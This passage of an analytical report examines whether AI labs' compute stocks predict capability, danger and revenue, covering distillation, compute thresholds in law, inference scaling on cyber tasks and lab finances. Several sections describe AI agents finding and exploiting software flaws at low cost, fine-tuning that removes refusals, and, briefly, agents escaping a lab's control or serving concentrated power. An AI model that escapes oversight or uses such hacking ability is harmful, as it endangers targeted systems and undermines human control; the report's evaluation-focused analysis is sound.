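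That match doesn't prove that Moonshot relied on distillation. The company says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation is a quick way to get a model to start reasoning but denies that it is the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's earlier accusations and judged DeepSeek's use of Claude too small to affect DeepSeek's next major model, but found that Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more widely. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stricter rules on distillation and exports, argues that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back and that distillation and gaps in export controls have kept them close.

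New restrictions may help to separate the two explanations. American labs have become better at blocking distillation, and since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that less distillation would soon slow updates to existing models, because distillation mostly helps with training after pretraining. He expected less compute to delay the large pretraining runs behind the next generation.

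Both may already be affecting Z.ai. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay the release into 2027.

Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad, which it could not replace inside China. If it loses all of that capacity, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Doubling the interval would alone make its newest model about three months older on average. If Moonshot slows down much more than DeepSeek, which has been working with Huawei on Chinese hardware, that would suggest compute is the cause. But the rule has not yet had its full effect, because some data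 centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Moonshot's forecast also comes from unnamed insiders.

### Large gaps and small ones

Compute predicts capability best when the gap between labs is large. A lab with ten times the compute of another should be seven to ten months ahead, a lead too long for the timing of any one release to erase. Over several years, a lab whose compute stops growing will probably fall behind. OpenAI has 46% more compute than Anthropic, which should put it less than two months ahead, and a single late release or an unusually good training run can reverse a lead that small.

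A model can outperform rivals that had far more compute, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K3 did. Forecasts based on compute are therefore safer for groups of labs than for individual labs. For example, it is safer to predict that American labs will stay ahead of Chinese labs next year than that SpaceXAI will stay ahead of Moonshot.

The advantage of a large stock may also shrink over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models an industry in which every developer gets better chips and algorithms. In that model, AI systems with small budgets catch up with the frontier in the long run. One reason is that, under the scaling law, a leader and its follower both approach the same minimum loss, so the difference in their losses shrinks even if the leader always has ten times as much effective compute.

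Labs that are behind would catch up more slowly if leading labs kept more of their methods secret. Leading labs can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, which Epoch AI thinks could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

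## Whether compute indicates dangerous capability

A lab with far more compute than its rivals will probably have somewhat more capable models, and some people infer that it also poses more danger. A dangerous capability is an ability to give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or to act beyond human control. The text of California's AI law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

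Capability is only part of risk. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, whether anyone wants to do harm with it, and how well the likely targets defend themselves. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, for example, but polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults facing cyber incidents, Epoch AI reported. (Polls of individuals would miss a few very damaging attacks on companies or governments.)

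### The 2024 debate

Governments began using training compute as a warning sign in 2023, and two papers from 2024 set out most of the arguments. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the practice in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reasoning that more training compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is loose, so they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

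Heim and Koessler still preferred compute to the alternatives for practical reasons. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and so before anyone can test the model. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Unless developers find better methods, they can't reduce the figure to escape a rule without making the model weaker. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for testing. The test results would then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

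Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for any fixed threshold. Hooker noted that no policy had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that small models were beating much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, and developers can train a small model on far more text. But Hooker also observed that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs, and this omission has since become a much bigger problem.

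Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after pretraining to be incremental and unlikely to let a model catch up with one pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. DeepSeek's R1 soon cast doubt on this, because reinforcement learning improved it a lot with little extra training compute.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This has not held for individual models. If Epoch AI's speculative compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are roughly right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

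Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some support them, some want to avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures that track risk more closely.

### Dangerous skills that need little compute

The argument for using compute as an indicator of danger assumes that dangerous skills come with general ability. Specialised biology tools are the clearest exception. Programs that predict the shape of a protein, such as AlphaFold 2, generally need about a hundredth of the training compute that general-purpose models need, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and researchers have not established how they improve with scale. By that ratio, a biology tool comparable to a 10²⁶ FLOP general model would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, well under every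 general threshold in force. Lowering the threshold to cover it would also cover many developers whose work has nothing to do with weapons.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise says that a system trained on unusual data may be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. To be dangerous, though, a biology tool must be useful to somebody who could make and release a pathogen, which may require laboratory skills the tool doesn't provide. A general model that can explain the steps and correct mistakes may help a novice more. The exception therefore matters most for experts who already have a laboratory.

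Some harms need even less compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with the compute that ordinary academic and business projects use. Somebody could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the compute of one academic experiment, so no compute threshold could by itself separate harmful campaigns from ordinary projects. But the laws on frontier models aim mainly at dangers like biological weapons, which are different in kind from spam on that scale.

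Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because it lets a small model acquire much of a stronger one's ability with little compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the example of using a large model to train a smaller one that stays under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model might still fall under the EU's rules for models above the threshold, because regulators can also classify a model by its abilities. New York's lawmakers originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

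Further training of an existing model takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That can be enough to add a skill or to remove a refusal to help with harmful requests. Counting the extra compute barely helps a regulator, since a total of 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is almost the same as 10²⁵. California's abandoned SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, covering any model made by fine-tuning another covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Few people who wanted to remove safeguards would need anywhere near that much.

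### More compute at run time

A model's abilities also depend on how much work it is allowed to do on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, has measured this for hacking. It gives an AI agent a task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and stops the agent once it has used a set number of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents with a limit of 50 million tokens solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The average attempt at the highest limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

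AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. At the lower limit, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so the gain from twenty times the tokens equalled about 13 months of progress at that rate.

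A separate group, Lyptus Research, got a similar result. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

No training threshold would cover any of this. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 50 million tokens, which is a millionth of the EU's training threshold. A regulator could hardly set a limit low enough to stop such an attempt without also stopping ordinary programming work.

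How far can run-time compute replace training compute? Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, used a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute

If a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP runs with 10,000 times the usual compute, it gains the equivalent of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training compute, and should perform about as well as a model trained on nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord thought this could make regulating by training compute unworkable.

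Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the idea on published benchmark results and reached a less alarming conclusion. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten required about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute at run time, or a factor of 25. That is almost exactly Ord's rule, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is 0.71. In the worked example, on a test of hard science questions, the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens and the larger one 111,300, a factor of 14, so the exchange rate may be somewhat better than stated. The two disagree about how far the exchange can go. In the benchmark data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every budget. A 10²⁴ model would therefore probably stop benefiting from more tokens long before it reached the level of a 10²⁷ model.

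AISI's results support both sides. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a well-trained model remains valuable. But extra tokens now keep helping up to larger budgets than before. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated network attacks when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens. Agents benefit most on tasks where they can check their own work, such as testing an exploit. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Nobody can check a new pathogen as quickly as an exploit, so results on hacking are a poor guide to biological weapons.

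### Open models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately. Its developer can't monitor what people do with it, block a user or withdraw it, and users can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The same capability is therefore riskier in an open model than in a closed one.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in October 2026. Epoch AI found that it matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, using an index that combines scores from cyber benchmarks. Other estimates are close:

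| Source | Open models tested | Lag in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Several | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The July figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show further narrowing, and the two figures come from different tests. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI puts it at about four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

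A model half a year behind the frontier can still do real damage. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser become public shortly before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out the flaws and build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

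The lag makes it hard to set a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a closed model first reaches some dangerous level of hacking ability with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above California's threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year, then six and a half months later the developer of an open model could reach the same level with 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would cover the closed model, which has monitoring and safeguards, but not the open one. Within one to two years, the compute needed would fall tenfold.

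The number of models above the threshold also keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Many of them will be unremarkable by then. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous models and covers more harmless ones.

Moving the threshold solves only one of these problems at a time. Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts to cover a certain percentage of each year's models. That keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold rises with the frontier and drops models that are as dangerous as they were last year. Lowering the threshold to follow algorithmic efficiency would keep those models covered, but it would also regulate more universities and small companies every year. Which direction is right depends partly on whether defences improve. If companies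 use the six months before open models catch up to find and fix their weaknesses, an ability that was dangerous in a closed model in April may be much less dangerous in an open model in October.

### One training run or a whole stock

These thresholds all apply to a single training run, which needs only a small part of a frontier lab's stock. At 40% utilisation, about 3,250 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and 32,500 can perform 10²⁶. SpaceXAI, which had the smallest stock of the five labs at the end of 2025, had nearly 200 times as many H100-equivalents as the lower threshold requires. All five labs could easily pass either threshold, so comparing the size of their stocks doesn't help to distinguish them by this measure.

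A lab's stock of chips also matters because it limits how many copies of a model the lab can run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord quotes this estimate but adds that if a model needs 100 times as much run-time compute to do its best work, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

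AISI's results allow a rough estimate for current agents. A task that takes a person an hour costs an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work costs billions. Take a lab with a million H100e, about what Anthropic or Meta's lab had at the end of 2025, and suppose it gives half of them to agents:

1. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.
2. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each, so one chip processes about 7.1 million tokens an hour.
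3. If an hour of human work takes 3 million tokens, the chip does 2.4 hours of human work every hour.
4. Half a million chips do the work of 1.2 million people at any moment.

The agents would also work nights and weekends, running 168 hours a week while people work about 40, so their output would equal that of about 5 million full-time employees. The number is much lower for longer tasks. If a 40-hour task takes a billion tokens, each hour of human work takes 25 million tokens, and the agents would do the work of only about 140,000 people at a time, or 600,000 full-time employees.

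The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It counts the full computation for every token, although agents mostly reread text that the chips have already stored, so the true number could be much higher. It could also be lower, because chips that generate text one token at a time rarely get near 40% of their peak, the best models may be several times larger than assumed, and AISI's figures come from the cheapest successful attempts. AISI's figures also cover only programming and hacking, and running more copies of an agent doesn't help with a job it can't do at all.

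A second method gives a similar order of magnitude. In the SemiAnalysis tests of recorded coding sessions, eight B300s ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once, or 48 each. Half a million H100e is about 200,000 B300s, which could run nearly 10 million sessions. If the fleet consisted of older H200s, and Epoch AI's eightfold difference between the generations held, it could run about 3 million. A session counts for less than a worker because it may be slow or get stuck.

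### What many copies could do

An outside attacker often doesn't need a large stock of compute. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a system, and attempts succeed or fail independently, 60 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success and cost $600 at $10 each. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent may fail for the same reason each time. On the assumptions above, half a million H100e could run about 70,000 attempts per hour, at 50 million tokens each. That capacity would matter to a government planning attacks on thousands of targets, or to a lab whose own agents had escaped its control.

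The most discussed danger of a large stock of compute is faster AI research. Ord describes how a lab could use run-time compute to train better models, a method called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used this method to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero. It started with a model that suggested moves without looking ahead. A search program ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the two together were slower but played better than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the two together would do, and repeated the process with the improved model.

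Go has clear winners, so the program could always measure whether it was improving. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but much other work doesn't. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that labs have built such a loop for general models, although the conditions look favourable. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, which makes it cheaper to generate good training examples. It is still disputed whether a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the process down. If it would, a large stock of chips matters more, because a lab would need them for both its agents and the agents' experiments.

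Running many copies of an AI model could also concentrate power. Governments and companies depend on employees, who can refuse an order or report it. An organisation with a million obedient agents would depend less on employees. Rules aimed at compute could make this worse if they gave a few companies or officials control over who may use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges this danger, though it recommends compute as a point of control.

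A lab's stock of computing power is a better indicator of these dangers than of what any one model can do, but it still shows only what the lab could run. A million copies of a model that can't hack won't break into a well-defended system, and a lab may use most of its chips to answer customers' questions.

### What the laws measure

Current laws look mainly at single training runs, and none in the table uses a lab's total stock.

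| Rule | What it measures | Where the line is | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train one model | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | Compute used to train one model, plus the developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year for the fuller duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California | The same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
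| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Compute used to train one model; speed of one computing cluster | 10²⁶ operations; 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| MIRI treaty proposal | Compute used in one training run | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Proposal |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the Act's introductory text, compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data counts toward this total. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

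California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too. Any developer that passes 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This last requirement comes closest to addressing the danger of a lab using a large stock of computing power for internal research, but it applies only to developers that have already passed the threshold on a single model.

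New York's original RAISE Act used a test closer to a measure of total compute. It applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate, according to Cooley. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $100 million on compute in about a day. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the spending test with California's revenue test and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

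A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but revenue has little to do with danger. A company that used investors' money to train a very capable model before it had many customers would escape the fuller duties in both states.

The revoked US order went further than any of these laws on hardware. It required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal connections, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, or half as many counting 8-bit ones. Such a rule lets a government find the largest machines, which it must do before it can inspect or restrict them. But it would not cover a company that spread the same chips over several smaller sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that training across many sites undermines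 such rules, although SpaceX's reported trouble linking its data centres suggests that such training is still difficult.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has made the strictest proposal. Its proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit training after the main run to 10²³ FLOP, according to Ruiloba Portilla. DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. About 325 H100s, or 41 servers of eight chips, can reach the 10²⁴ limit in 90 days, so inspectors would have to track very small clusters or cap their size. Unlike a limit on training, a cap would also limit how many agents each site could run.

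Another option is to regulate companies as a whole. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* lists thresholds based on an organisation's properties among the ideas that policymakers have hardly explored. Once a company qualified, the rules could cover everything it does, including distilled models, experiments and agents it never releases. Total compute would be a more relevant test than revenue, because compute limits how much research a company can do and how many agents it can run. But the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab show how hard this test would be to apply from outside, so a regulator would need the companies to report how they divide their chips. A rule for large companies would also not cover a small developer that releases a dangerous open model.

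*Beyond Training* (2026) calls training thresholds necessary but not sufficient, because all the existing ones ignore the compute used to run a model. They may not be necessary, since a law could define frontier models by their performance instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines them this way, as general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best. GPT-5 and GLM-5.3 would both have qualified on release under that definition, regardless of their compute. But nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, and AISI's experience shows that a cheap test can badly understate that performance.

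Compute is therefore most useful for deciding whom to examine first. It gives a regulator a short list of developers early enough to ask about security before there is a model to steal. Only tests of the model and its safeguards can then show how dangerous it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, tested GLM-5.2 directly and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. A low compute figure could not have justified that judgement, and it can't show that a model is safe. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training that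 the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check.

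## Whether compute indicates economic value

Investors often treat a large stock of compute as a sign of future earnings, because a lab cannot sell more AI work than its chips can do. But "economic value" can mean a lab's revenue or the profit left after costs such as chips and staff. It can also mean the value of the chips as assets, which their owner can rent out, or the benefit of AI to its users and the wider economy, which may be more or less than what customers pay.

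A lab's stock of compute is a good guide to what that compute would rent for, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the market rental price. It also limits the lab's revenue when chips are scarce. It is weak evidence of profit, because every extra chip adds to costs whether or not it adds to sales. It is even weaker evidence of benefit, which depends on what people do with the AI's work.

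### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that it then fell to $1.72. OpenAI's ratio is lower. CNA, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company expected $36 billion of revenue in 2026, while its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute.

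| Lab and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | $36 billion | $50 billion | $0.72 |
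| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 (projected) | $840 billion | $856 billion | $0.98 |

Anthropic's compute spending grew about sixfold between its first and third rows, while its revenue grew about 31-fold. A forecast that revenue would grow in proportion to compute spending would have been too low by a factor of about five.

Anthropic links the rise to capacity it had ordered 12 to 18 months ahead, which did not change with demand. Suppose a lab pays $5 billion a quarter for its chips whatever its sales are. If customers spend $5 billion, the ratio of revenue to compute spending is 1. If they then spend $10 billion, the ratio doubles. The lab could earn the extra revenue without new chips by using idle ones, raising prices, serving each request more efficiently or taking chips from research. If revenue then fell by half, the ratio would also halve.

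The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic bought about half its compute at short notice. If that half cost twice the normal price, as the SpaceX chips seem to, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $2.5 billion less and the ratio would have been about 2.3. Anthropic has not published the premium, and the second-quarter bill may also have included some expensive capacity, so chip prices may explain all or only part of the fall.

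Comparing the two labs is harder because Anthropic counts all sales of its models through cloud companies as revenue and OpenAI does not. If Anthropic had counted only a fifth of those sales, as OpenAI did before 2026, and none of the compute behind them, its ratio for the first half of 2026 would have been about 1.3 instead of 1.8. OpenAI also has many more free users than Anthropic. It had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026 and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

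OpenAI's two figures for 2026 are also forecasts, and they became public months apart. By October its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion, and it expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The ratio for late 2026 may therefore be better than 0.72, though compute spending was rising too. But none of these corrections seems large enough to bring OpenAI's ratio level with Anthropic's.

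The revenue ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic changed much faster than their computing power could. OpenAI started 2026 with roughly 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and probably more than twice the revenue. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, while OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as OpenAI expected for the whole year.

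Large differences in compute seem to go with differences in revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although their best models are only months behind. Less compute is one possible reason, and another is that Chinese developers give many of their models away.

### The shortage of 2026

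Anthropic says customers want more than it can serve, and its actions fit that claim. It limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. It also cut usage quotas at busy hours. In its search for new data centres, it began considering 200-megawatt sites, which were smaller than it had wanted, and later accepted sites as small as 50 megawatts. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, called computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

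Prices are better evidence than the company's own statements, because other buyers also help set them. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive, so a rising price for existing chips suggests buyers could not get enough of them.

But the shortage limited Anthropic's revenue partly because Anthropic chose to reserve compute for training and research. It could have used some of that compute to serve more customers, at the risk of having a worse model to sell the next year.

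In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much AI work the world's chips could do and compared it with demand. The estimate is for a hypothetical case in which all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s run one open model, Kimi K2.6, and each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. The model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token.

A rack of 72 chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines its speed. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, before any correction for real-world losses, the two times are:

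arithmetic time ≈ 1.5 × number of users (in milliseconds)

data time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × number of users (in milliseconds)

Fetching the model's parameters from memory once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 869 milliseconds. Each fetch serves every user on the rack, so sharing it among more users makes each answer cheaper. With 100 users, the rack finishes all their answers in 0.92 seconds, generating about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, it takes 1.3 seconds but generates about 667,000 tokens per second, six times as many. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit and tokens per second stop rising. Two labs with identical racks could therefore have very different revenue per chip if one had many more customers.

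Epoch AI then allowed for a common trick in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It also compared its predictions with 111 real tests, which suggested that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The final estimates depend heavily on the length of the input:

| Input tokens per request (1,000 output tokens) | World supply, output tokens per second |
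|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

To estimate demand, Epoch AI multiplied the number of software engineers who use AI every day, about 14 million, by per-person figures from two technology companies. Meta's staff averaged about a million output tokens a day each. Apple allowed some engineers to spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. At those rates, the 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that supply is growing 3.4-fold a year, while total token use has been growing about tenfold.

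At those rates, demand of 200 million tokens a second would overtake the supply for the longest requests in about ten months, but would take more than four years to overtake the supply for the shortest. The forecast of a shortage therefore applies mainly to agents, which have long inputs, and much less to ordinary chat.

The demand figures are much weaker than the supply figures. Apple's $300 is a maximum, and few employers could afford it for every engineer. The tenfold growth combines small and large models and occurred while many prices were falling, so it does not show how demand for one model would grow at a fixed price. The supply estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power, including all TPUs, which lowers it, but also assumes that no GB200 or GB300 is training a model, which raises it.

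Later evidence suggests that demand was growing less reliably than the May trend implied. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Large customers were capping their engineers' AI spending, and daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, had grown tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

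Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possible explanation that demand for Claude is close to saturation. thezvi instead blames a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, and expected growth to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was still paying high prices for extra chips that quarter, which fits the second explanation better. Either way, more chips help a lab's revenue only if customers prefer its model.

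### What the chips are worth to their owner

SpaceX rented Colossus chips to Anthropic, and had reason to think it would earn less by using them for Grok. The deal shows how much a fleet's rental value can differ from its value to the owner's own lab. Chips can be valuable even if their owner's models are unpopular, as long as another company's models are popular.

The rental value of computing power depends as much on the hourly price as on the number of chips. A million H100e rented all year would bring in about $14 billion at $1.60 an hour, which is near the top of the range for long contracts in 2025. At the $3.20 an hour that Anthropic seems to be paying SpaceX, they would bring in $28 billion. If the shortage ended, the same chips could lose half their rental value.

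Loan terms for AI hardware suggest that lenders aren't certain it will hold its value. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the racks as collateral. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the racks doesn't raise enough. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Some of the difference is because the unguaranteed lenders are also last in line for repayment, but a guarantee would be worth very little to lenders who were certain the racks would hold their value. Broadcom has since given similar support to a $63 billion lease, according to Dina.

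OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so most of this value belongs to their suppliers. A lab can instead benefit from a contract priced below the market. If it agreed to pay $1.60 an hour and the market price rises to $3.20, it pays half as much as rivals buying at the new price. If the market price falls below $1.60, it pays more than they do.

### Cheaper answers

Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Partner fees and marketing cost another 19 cents. In September 2026 the company said that a lower price and better efficiency made Opus 5.5 about 40% cheaper per task for customers than Opus 5, and that it had preserved its margins.

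A fleet of fixed size can therefore do more work each year, but the lab may not capture the extra value. Suppose a new model needs 40% less chip time for a task and the lab cuts its price by 40%. Each chip-hour still brings in the same revenue, but customers get 67% more work per dollar. Neither the lab's stock of compute nor its revenue per dollar of compute would show the improvement.

If the lower price attracts enough new work, the chips stay fully used. If it doesn't, the lab needs fewer chips to serve everyone and can use the rest for research, rent them out or leave them idle.

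### Commitments and profit

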